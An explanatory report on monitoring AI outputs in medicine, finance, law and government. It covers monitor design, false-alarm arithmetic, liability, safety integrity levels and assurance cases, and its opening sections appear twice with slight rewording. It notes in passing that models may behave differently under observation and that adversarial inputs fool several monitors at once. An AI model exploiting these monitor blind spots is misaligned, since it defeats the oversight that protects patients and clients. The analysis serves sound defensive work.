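# Monitoring AI outputs in medicine, finance, law and government: requirements, assurance standards and accountability

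## What an output monitor does and how its failures are counted

An output monitor checks what an AI system produces. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a second AI model that scores the first one's answers, or a person who reads a draft before it goes out. Any of these can pass an output, block it, correct it, send it to someone for a decision, or record it. Hospitals, banks, law firms and public agencies have particular reason to want such checks, because an output there can lead directly to a dose, a payment, a court filing or a refused benefit. Developers also train their models to avoid harmful answers and test them before release, but Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that neither measure can cover every prompt a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) will receive in use.

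### The parts of a monitor

The narrowest monitors read only the finished answer. Others also read the user's question, the earlier conversation, the documents the answer draws on, or the action the system is about to take. A monitor's inputs limit what it can find. For example, a filter that receives only the text "take two tablets" cannot detect that the patient is a small child.

A monitor may miss more harm when it lacks context. In a test published in *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) sent 2,332 synthetic messages to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The service screens people's messages rather than AI outputs, but it has the same parts as an output monitor. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, paid for the study. The service flagged 95.1% of messages written by a perpetrator but only 63.6% of those in which a bystander reported harm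 to someone else. Tuzhykov had left out the context settings that the service offers for reports of harm, which may explain some of the gap.

The monitor then applies a test, and *guardscope* (2026) describes several kinds in current use. Toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails let a developer write a fixed sequence of checks to run before and after the model answers. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard are separate AI models that label a prompt or response as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Tools such as Presidio find and remove sensitive data. A human reviewer also applies a test, based on written criteria or professional judgement.

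Many automated tests return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the design that Schirmer and colleagues study, a verifier model estimates at each step how likely it is that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed value, λ. To choose λ, the operator takes *n* examples that people have already labelled and picks the largest λ for which

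n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where R(λ) is the share of safe examples that would set off an alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. The second term is a penalty for small samples. With a tolerance of 1%, fewer than 99 labelled examples can never be enough, even if none of them sets off a false alarm. The guarantee holds on average, and only while live outputs resemble the labelled ones.

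Changing the threshold cannot make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems using different scores. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the model's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no effort to collect, caught about half.

The monitor then acts on the score, and this step can fail even when the score is good. On English messages about gambling harm, the service Tuzhykov tested rated every harmful message riskier than any harmless one, but it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. On that set, a different cut-off would have caught all of them with no false alarms.

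Blocking is the simplest action, but it leaves the user with nothing, or with a second attempt that may fail in the same way. The system can instead repair the output by rewriting it and checking it again. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on outputs from four leading models. Repair ended in an acceptable output 96.9% of the time, against 49.1% for blocking and retrying. However, the repair method with the highest success rate also made the outputs 22.3% less useful. A gentler method, in which the model revised its own answer in response to feedback, succeeded 86.6% of the time on faults that rewriting can fix, with no significant loss of usefulness. In medicine or law, I would treat the 96.9% figure with some caution, because an answer can pass a safety check after the rewrite has removed the part the reader needed.

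A monitor's records determine what anyone can find out later. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) logs each decision with the version of the policy in force, the time taken and the final outcome. Its routine metrics leave out the prompts and responses. This protects privacy, but an investigator who has only those metrics can't see what the monitor let through.

Finally, an escalated output has to reach someone who can act on it. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability measures for LLM applications, describes a working escalation path as one with specified triggers, named parties and response times. Whoever receives the case also needs override authority, meaning the formal right to refuse, change or replace the output.

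## What an output monitor does and how its failures are counted

An output monitor checks what an AI system produces. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a second AI model that scores the first one's answers, or a person who reads a draft before it goes out. It can pass, block, correct or record an output, or send it to someone for a decision. Hospitals, banks, law firms and public agencies have particular reason to want such checks, because an output can lead directly to a dose, a payment, a court filing or a refused benefit. Developers also train their models to avoid harmful answers and test them before release, but Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, point out that these measures cannot cover every prompt a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) will receive in use.

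### The parts of a monitor

The narrowest kind of monitor reads only the finished answer. Others also read the user's question, the earlier conversation, the documents the answer is based on, or the action the system is about to take. What a monitor reads limits what it can find. For example, a filter that reads only "take two tablets" cannot detect that the patient is a small child.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent 2,332 synthetic messages to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The messages imitated those written by people rather than AI outputs, but the service has the same parts as an output monitor. The software company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. The service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of those in which a bystander reported harm to someone else. Tuzhykov did not use the settings that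 the service offers for reports of harm, so missing context may explain some of the gap.

The monitor then applies a test, and *guardscope* (2026) describes several kinds. Toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails let a developer write a fixed sequence of checks to run around the model's answer. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard are separate AI models that label a prompt or response as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Tools such as Presidio find and remove sensitive data. A human reviewer also applies a test, using written criteria or professional judgement.

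Many automated tests return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the design that Schirmer and colleagues study, a verifier model estimates at each step how likely it is that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed value, λ. To choose λ, the operator takes *n* examples with known labels and picks the largest λ for which

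n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where R(λ) is the share of safe examples that would set off an alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. The second term is a penalty for small samples. With a tolerance of 1%, fewer than 99 labelled examples can never be enough, even if none of them sets off a false alarm. The guarantee holds on average, and only while live outputs resemble the labelled ones.

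Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that separates correct outputs from wrong ones poorly. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems at a false alarm rate of about 30%. A dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor using the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra work to collect, caught about half.

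The monitor then acts on the score, and this step can fail even when the score is good. On English messages about gambling harm, the risk scores in Tuzhykov's test separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A different cut-off would have caught them all with no false alarms on that set.

Blocking is the simplest action, but it leaves the user with nothing, or with a second attempt that may fail in the same way. The alternative is repair, in which the system rewrites the output and checks it again. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared the two on outputs from four leading models. Repair ended in a passing output 96.9% of the time, against 49.1% for blocking and retrying, but the repair method with the highest success rate also made the outputs 22.3% less useful. Another method, in which the model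 revised its own answer in response to feedback, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the kinds of fault that rewriting can fix, with no significant loss of usefulness. Losing usefulness matters in medicine or law, where a rewrite might pass a safety check because it dropped information the reader needed.

What a monitor records determines what anyone can find out later. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) logs each decision with the version of the policy in force, the time taken and the final outcome. Its routine metrics leave out prompts and responses to protect privacy, so an investigator who has only those metrics can't see what the monitor let through.

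Finally, an escalated output has to reach someone who can act on it. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, escalation paths specify triggers, named parties and response times. Whoever receives the case also needs override authority, the formal right to refuse, change or replace the output.

### Before or after the output takes effect

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that customers of Amazon's cloud service can choose between. In synchronous mode, the guardrail scans each piece of a response before showing it, so the user waits a little longer. In asynchronous mode, the user sees the text immediately while the scan runs in the background. The guardrail can then block the rest of a bad answer, but not the part already on the screen, and it cannot mask sensitive information. How much of a bad answer the user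 sees depends on how quickly the monitor flags it. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, the simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

Human review divides in a similar way. A reviewer "in the loop" examines each output before it goes out, while a supervisor "on the loop" watches the system's aggregate behaviour. The supervisor may notice that refusals of one kind have doubled, which a reviewer reading single cases could easily miss, but by then some people have already been refused. Once a bank has sent a payment or a nurse has given a drug, later review can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat. *LAAF* notes repeated warnings in the literature that in-the-loop review decays into "ceremonial sign-off" when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

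A monitor can fail in two ways. It may never flag the harmful output, which is a failure to detect. Or it may flag the output correctly, but nobody reads the alert, the reader lacks the authority to intervene, or the response comes too late. Lawsuits against OpenAI over flagged conversations concern this second kind, a failure to act. Better classifiers reduce only failures to detect, and they can make failures to act more likely if they send more alerts to the same number of people.

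### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a monitor detects harmful outputs. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Because precision is calculated over flagged outputs rather than over all harmful or all harmless ones, a monitor can score well on the other two measures and very badly on precision.

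Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs a year and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Passed | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are correct, a precision of about 4.3%. Reviewers will see about 22 false alarms for every real case. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes 1,740 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 98% for this one.

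Precision is so low because harmful outputs are rare. If π is the share of outputs that are harmful, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

and when π is tiny, even a small false-positive rate dominates the bottom line. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of harmful cases in the vendor's test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two sets of data in which 100% and 82% of the items were true cases. On a third set, where only 10.5% were, its precision was 18.3%. The formula had predicted 17.7%.

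It is usually better to lower the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, 8.3% of its interventions are correct. Cutting the wrongful interruptions to 0.1% raises this to 47.4%. The same tenfold cut in the million-output example would leave 1,998 false alarms and a precision of about 31%. Another remedy is to run the check only at high-value decision points, where harm may be more common. False alarms may also cause little trouble there. For example, a bank can reasonably accept many needless phone calls before large transfers.

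Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody has flagged them. *Persona Guardrail* separates the rate at which a monitor blocks outputs, which can be read from its logs, from its error rates, which require examples with known labels or independent judgement. Spot checks can easily overlook misses. In the example, about one passed output in 9,800 is harmful, so an auditor who reads 1,000 passed outputs at random has a 90% chance of finding no misses, a result compatible with 100 harmful outputs a year.

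### Moving the threshold

An operator who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold for an alarm, but this causes more false alarms. How many more depends on the monitor. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it decides, and averaged the results over nine sets of test data. Applying those averages to the same million outputs gives the following results.

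| False-positive rate | Recall | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% (default setting) | 76.9% | 769 | 231 | 152,847 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 460 | 540 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 322 | 678 | 29,970 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 138 | 862 | 9,990 | 1.4% |

Going from the strictest setting to the default catches 631 more harmful outputs and adds about 143,000 false alarms, or about 226 for each extra catch. Whether this is worth it can't be settled with statistics, because it depends on the consequences of a miss and who pays for the reviewing. Safety standards may take part of the choice away from the operator by setting a target for the failure rate.

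The design of the test matters as much as the setting. Chegini and colleagues found that the classifier's recall at the 1% limit was 13.8% with the written reasoning and 40.0% without it. The reasoning made the classifier more accurate overall, but it also led it to assign higher confidence to its mistakes, so a stricter threshold no longer filtered them out. These figures come from a small 2025 model. The service that Tuzhykov tested in October 2026 flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones, on different and possibly easier material. Its recall fell to 67.9% on a small control set from an AI model that had written none of the main test data, which suggests that the 88.6% figure is optimistic.

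### What practitioners find missing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who monitor AI systems what obstacles they face. It published the results in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), which it announced on its *New Report* page on March 9, 2026. The report uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of an AI system after its release, so output monitors are only one part of its subject.

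Their team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. They put the total at over 250 participants, although the attendance figures they give for the three sessions add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The result is a careful catalogue of what practitioners worried about in mid-2025, and not a measurement of how often monitors fail. It has six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties:

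| Category | Question | A difficulty that affects outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No reliable reference for a correct output |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many components |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Users ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently under observation |
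| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident logs overlook harm spread thinly over many people |

The lack of reference labels, or "ground truth", is probably the most serious of these problems for an output monitor, because nobody can calculate recall without them. Labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far performance may move from them before someone must investigate. Scattered logs make a miss harder to investigate, because the investigator has to piece together what the model, the filter and the reviewer each did.

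Other complaints, including the pace of change, the cost of monitoring and a lack of trusted guidance, came up in all six categories. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list that question as open.

### Who may answer for a miss

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of AI systems from deployers. *Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and so is a lawyer in sole practice who drafts with a chatbot. Under *Article 25*,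 which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Professionals who use AI, such as doctors and lawyers, also owe the duties of their profession. In England, a group of senior technology lawyers set these out in July 2026 in a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. Whittaker, a member of the supporting expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, according to the statement, a professional may be negligent for failing to check AI outputs effectively, and also for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. The statement is not binding, and few such cases have reached the courts.

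A monitor vendor supplies the filter or guardrail model and may never deal with the person harmed. Its responsibility will depend largely on its contracts. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source tools. A regulator sets requirements, investigates and can order changes. If it is held responsible for a miss at all, it is for weak supervision, not for the output.

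Who is at fault may depend on which part of the monitor failed. If the classifier gave a dangerous answer a safe score, that suggests the vendor or provider is at fault. If the score was right but the hospital had set the threshold too high or left nobody to read the alerts, the hospital seems more likely to be liable. The injured person may not need to establish who was at fault first. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, which cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool because it owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the trust may then seek a contribution from the party at fault.

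## Standards for a monitor that is relied on for safety

Engineers had to decide when to trust protective devices long before AI. A chemical plant may have a valve that does nothing for years and must then cut off the fuel when boiler pressure rises too far. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers such devices when they contain electronics or software, and the railway and car industries have adapted it. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a critical system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test in English law. Its drafters had machinery in mind, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on an output monitor faces the same question.

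### The safety function

IEC 61508 ranks designing out a hazard as the best way to reduce risk, followed by adding guards and protective devices, and then warning the user. An output monitor is a guard. In the standard's terms, a guard performs a safety function, which is "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. The definition appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the unchanged Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions.

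A safety requirement for a monitor must specify an event and the safe state that must follow. "Block harmful content" specifies neither. A hospital would need to write, for example, that if the assistant recommends a dose above the maximum for the child's weight, the family does not see the recommendation and a pharmacist receives the request within ten minutes. That requirement is testable. The monitor would need a separate requirement for each kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

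Some monitors don't fit the definition well. Ladkin points out that an airbag makes a crash less harmful but does not return the car to a safe state, and he suggests treating it as an "honorary safety function". A guardrail that cuts off a bad answer after the user has read the first half is similar.

The standard also defines harm narrowly, as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. This clearly covers an overdose, but not an invented court citation or a wrongly refused benefit. It covers a misdirected bank payment only if "damage to property" is read generously. Banks, courts and benefit agencies can use the methods of IEC 61508, but they could hardly claim to conform to it.

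Someone must also decide how many misses are tolerable. Ladkin complains that IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" without explaining who determines them. When he wrote, Germany had more than 5,000 road deaths a year and people kept driving, so its roads counted as safe under this definition. The standard gives the operator of an output monitor no further guidance, so the operator has to justify its own figure.

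### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependably a safety function must work. The analyst estimates the risk without the function and sets a level high enough to reduce that risk to a tolerable one. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

The unit used for a safety function's failure target depends on how often the function is needed. In low-demand operation, where it is needed no more than once a year, the target is a probability of failure each time it is needed. In high-demand or continuous operation, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

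| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly ceiling expressed in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | One failure in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | One in 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | One in 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | One in 11,400 years |

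The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs restates the low-demand column as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)* gives the same hourly figures for machinery, up to SIL 3.

The two units exist because an unreliable device can be acceptable when demands on it are rare. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a low-demand target follows from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of harmful events. If a boiler needs its valve once in ten years and the valve fails one time in twenty, an accident happens about once in 200 years. When demands are frequent, one will soon follow any failure, so the device's own failure rate has to be low enough to keep harmful events within the tolerable rate.

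The monitor in the earlier example checks a million outputs a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. That is nearly three a day, which counts as high demand. It misses 100 of them, or about 0.011 an hour, which is roughly a thousand times the SIL 1 ceiling. To get under the ceiling with the same traffic, it could miss only one harmful output in about 11,400, a recall of 99.991%. A vendor who wrongly used the low-demand column could place the same monitor at the edge of SIL 1, because a recall of 90% is a 10% probability of failure on demand.

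This is only an analogy, because the hourly limits that Pilz lists are for random hardware failures, and a classifier can miss an overdose while its hardware works properly. A miss may also cause no injury, because a parent or nurse may notice the mistake. If only one miss in a thousand led to an injury, the gap would disappear. The operator may count such later checks in its risk analysis, but it needs evidence that they work.

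### Why a good test score does not earn a level

Random failures, such as a relay wearing out, happen at unpredictable times, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands of relays knows roughly how many will fail each year. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation will remove it. Software faults are systematic, and so are most of a guardrail model's misses. For example, a model that has never learned a drug's street name will tend to miss questions that use it, whatever hardware it runs on.

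When a monitor systematically misses certain kinds of input, an average miss rate measured in one organisation may not hold in another. The service that Tuzhykov tested was much weaker on bystanders' reports than on perpetrators' messages, so an organisation that receives mostly bystanders' reports would see far more misses than one that receives few, even at the same settings.

For this reason IEC 61508 requires more than a low failure rate. According to ABB, an engineering company that sells safety equipment, a safety function must also meet conditions on its architecture and "systematic capability", and the weakest element limits the level of the whole.

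The architectural conditions cover how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of failures is either harmless or detected. In the machinery table that Pilz gives, a device with no spare channel cannot normally achieve any SIL if this share is below 60%. The equivalent problem for an output monitor is a classifier that wrongly labels an overdose as safe, without any sign of a fault. According to TR 5469, classifiers often fail in this way, with high confidence. A crash need not be dangerous, since the developer can make the system withhold every answer until the monitor responds.

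Systematic capability depends on how people specified, designed, reviewed and changed the system. IEC 61508 divides this work into a safety life cycle of 16 stages, from the first concept to disposal. Hazard analysis comes third, before detailed design. Ladkin criticises the standard's life-cycle diagram for showing only one such analysis, when people discover new hazards at almost every stage of a software project. The standard's text does require another analysis if later decisions change the basis for earlier decisions. If a vendor retrains a guardrail model every month, this could mean a new hazard analysis each time, because retraining may change what the model misses.

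### How much testing a claim needs

Enough testing can still support a claim about the miss rate. Suppose a tester gives the monitor *n* independent harmful cases and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Harmful cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
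|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The number of cases a monitor must pass without a miss is roughly three divided by the miss rate to be demonstrated. Demonstrating a rate of one in 11,400, which would match the SIL 1 ceiling in the example, takes about 34,000 cases without a miss. The tester should fix the number in advance. If the monitor misses a case and the developer corrects the fault, running the same cases again proves very little, because the developer has now adjusted the monitor to fit them.

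Real harmful cases are hard to collect in these numbers. When one output in a thousand is harmful, somebody has to read about 299,000 outputs to find 299 harmful ones. Finding 2,995 would mean reading everything the example system produces in three years. Testers therefore write cases themselves or generate them with another AI model, and the result applies to cases of that kind. The drop in recall on Tuzhykov's control set suggests how much the kind of case can affect the result.

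The cases must also be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of thirty questions would not be. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 2,995 cases are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. That is enough to support a miss rate below roughly 0.55%, rather than 0.1%.

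TR 5469 takes a similar approach to learned components. Designers should base the size and coverage of a test set on the target failure rate and the confidence they need. Coverage means including cases from across the conditions of use, which for a medical monitor might include several languages, unusual units and patients with more than one illness. Even a large test set can leave out any of these. TR 5469 also recommends simulating situations that are too rare or dangerous to test in reality, if the developer first checks the simulator against real results. After release, incident records add to the evidence, but they cover only the incidents that somebody notices.

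### Two monitors with the same blind spots

Adding a second monitor can reduce a high miss rate. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of those outputs. In the example, misses would fall from 100 a year to 10.

Suppose, however, that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in training data that both vendors used. The shared cause alone lets 2% of harmful outputs through. Each monitor misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and these coincide 0.64% of the time. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2.6%, or 26 misses a year. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *q* is the miss rate of each monitor and β is the shared fraction, then

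joint miss rate = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

As monitors are added, the misses they share soon make up most of the joint miss rate. A third monitor with the same blind spot would reduce that rate only to 2.05%, whereas three independent monitors would reach 0.1%. With better monitors, assuming independence produces a larger relative error. Two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful outputs have a joint miss rate of 0.01% if they are independent, and 0.21% if they share a fifth of their misses. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 2% of harmless outputs and either can raise an alarm, false alarms in the example rise from 19,980 to about 39,600 a year.

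AI models are likely to share some failures. According to TR 5469, adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool one model, generally fool models with other designs too. If a monitor uses AI, its developer has to consider how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. One technique that TR 5469 describes is to train a simpler network on the main model's outputs and use it to predict how far to trust them. Such a monitor could learn the main model's mistakes.

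A human reviewer fails in different ways from a classifier, which helps, but can also introduce new risks. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because they cannot understand why it is going so slowly. Similarly, a doctor who cannot see why a monitor blocked an answer might release it.

The operator can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same harmful cases and counting those that both miss. This test needs many cases. With 100 cases, the expected number of joint misses is one if the monitors are independent and between two and three if they share a fifth of their failures, which is too close to tell apart. With 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are 10 and 26, which are far enough apart to distinguish.

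### Whether SILs suit learned components

Many engineers would object that a SIL makes no sense for a machine-learning model. Most of their argument is in TR 5469, which notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Conventional safety software begins with a specification, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. In machine learning, the training data replaces the specification, so there is no separate statement of what the model should do in each case.

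The reviewer also cannot check safeguards one at a time, because adding examples of overdoses to the training data, for instance, may also change how the model treats questions about self-harm. Established measures of test coverage do not help much either, because the structure of a neural network does not correspond to the structure of the problem. The reviewer therefore has little basis for judging systematic capability, and a SIL for the model would be misleading because it would reflect only a failure rate.

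The level applies to the safety function as a whole, and a learned component need not meet it. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows of adequate ones. The program code that runs a neural network may belong to Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. TR 5469 also classifies AI by the role it plays. The monitors in the last column of the table are examples.

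| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A guardrail model blocks doses by itself |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A classifier flags doses for a pharmacist |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the result | A model suggests test cases for a fixed rule |
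| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An extra classifier reduces the number of bad doses that reach a fixed rule |
| D | Kept apart, with no effect on the safety function | A separate tool corrects the assistant's spelling |

At levels A to C, the scheme allows only models that finish learning before use. A monitor that keeps learning from its users' feedback would not qualify.

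A developer can therefore give the safety function to a conventional program and move the learned model to level C, where its failure does not make the risk unacceptable. For the child's dose, the program would look up the maximum in a table and block anything above it. Engineers know how to specify, review and test such a program.

The design is weaker when the output is free text, because something has to extract the drug, the amount and the child's weight before the program can compare the dose with the table. If a language model does this, the safety function again depends on a learned component. The developer could avoid this by making the assistant enter doses in fixed fields and not displaying doses anywhere else. TR 5469 also warns that very simple limits can restrict an AI component until it does little more than imitate the limiter, which leaves no reason to use it.

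The reply therefore works well for doses, payment limits and other hazards that a rule can describe. It works badly for answers that encourage self-harm or give subtly wrong legal advice, because no table lists every such answer. The objection still largely applies to these hazards. An operator can set a target miss rate and test against it, but should not call the result a SIL.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was published on January 8, 2024. It offers guidance and contains no requirements that a monitor could pass or fail. A three-part successor with the same title, the TS 22440 series, is in development. Part 1, which will contain requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2 describes planned guidance, including on the use of conventional safety functions around an AI system. Part 3,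 which contains the examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026. A vendor that advertises conformity with a draft is relying on a text that may still change.

### Assurance cases

When no single test can settle whether a system is safe enough, developers can write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to evidence. Engineers usually call it a safety case if the claim is about safety. According to Ladkin, the writer of a safety case documents the safety work and tries to show that it is sufficient. For the dose monitor, the main claim might be that families see at most one of the 1,000 excessive doses the assistant produces each year. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

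| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the important hazards | An analysis with pharmacists and parents | An incident of a kind that nobody listed |
| The monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of excessive doses | 2,995 independent cases with no misses | Test cases that resemble the training data |
| A flagged dose never reaches the family | Trials with the monitor slow or switched off | The assistant sends its answer when the monitor times out |
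| A pharmacist responds within ten minutes | Timed drills, including nights | A queue of false alarms at weekends |
| All of this remains true | Incident records and a retest after each update | The vendor changes the model without notice |

Only the second row concerns the classifier. Recall measures only detection, but an assurance case can also include failures to act.

The argument also needs a standard of acceptable risk, and TR 5469 lists several. One is the British test, which requires risk to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable. Another, the French GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a medical chatbot might meet the French test because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the telephone advice line it replaced, but fail the British test because the hospital left out a cheap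 additional check.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is based on the assurance case. It requires the developer to make a safety case and have it independently assessed. It lists many topics to consider but sets no pass mark for performance. A developer of output monitors could use the same method, but conformity would mean only that a reasoned argument exists and has passed a review. The people who write the argument usually want to release the product, so the value of the review depends largely on whether the assessor looks seriously for evidence against the argument.

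### Medical-device standards

ISO 14971 is the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and collect information after the device goes on sale. An output monitor inside a medical device would be a risk-control measure, so the manufacturer would have to verify that it is in place and effective. But each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow ISO 14971 and accept very different miss rates.

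IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, including design, testing, maintenance and changes. As amended in 2015, it sorts software into classes A, B and C according to the injury that a failure could contribute to, and the higher classes require more work. When classifying the software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail. A monitor with a recall of 99.9% therefore gets no easier treatment than one with 90%, although an independent safeguard outside the software may lower its class. Conformity gives a hospital reason to think that the manufacturer developed and changed the software carefully, but it does not provide a recall figure.

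### Certifying the organisation

Management-system standards have even less to do with how well a particular monitor performs. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and improvements. An outside body can certify that the organisation has such a system and follows it. A certified company could still sell a monitor that misses a third of harmful outputs, provided it had followed its own procedures in deciding to accept that miss rate.

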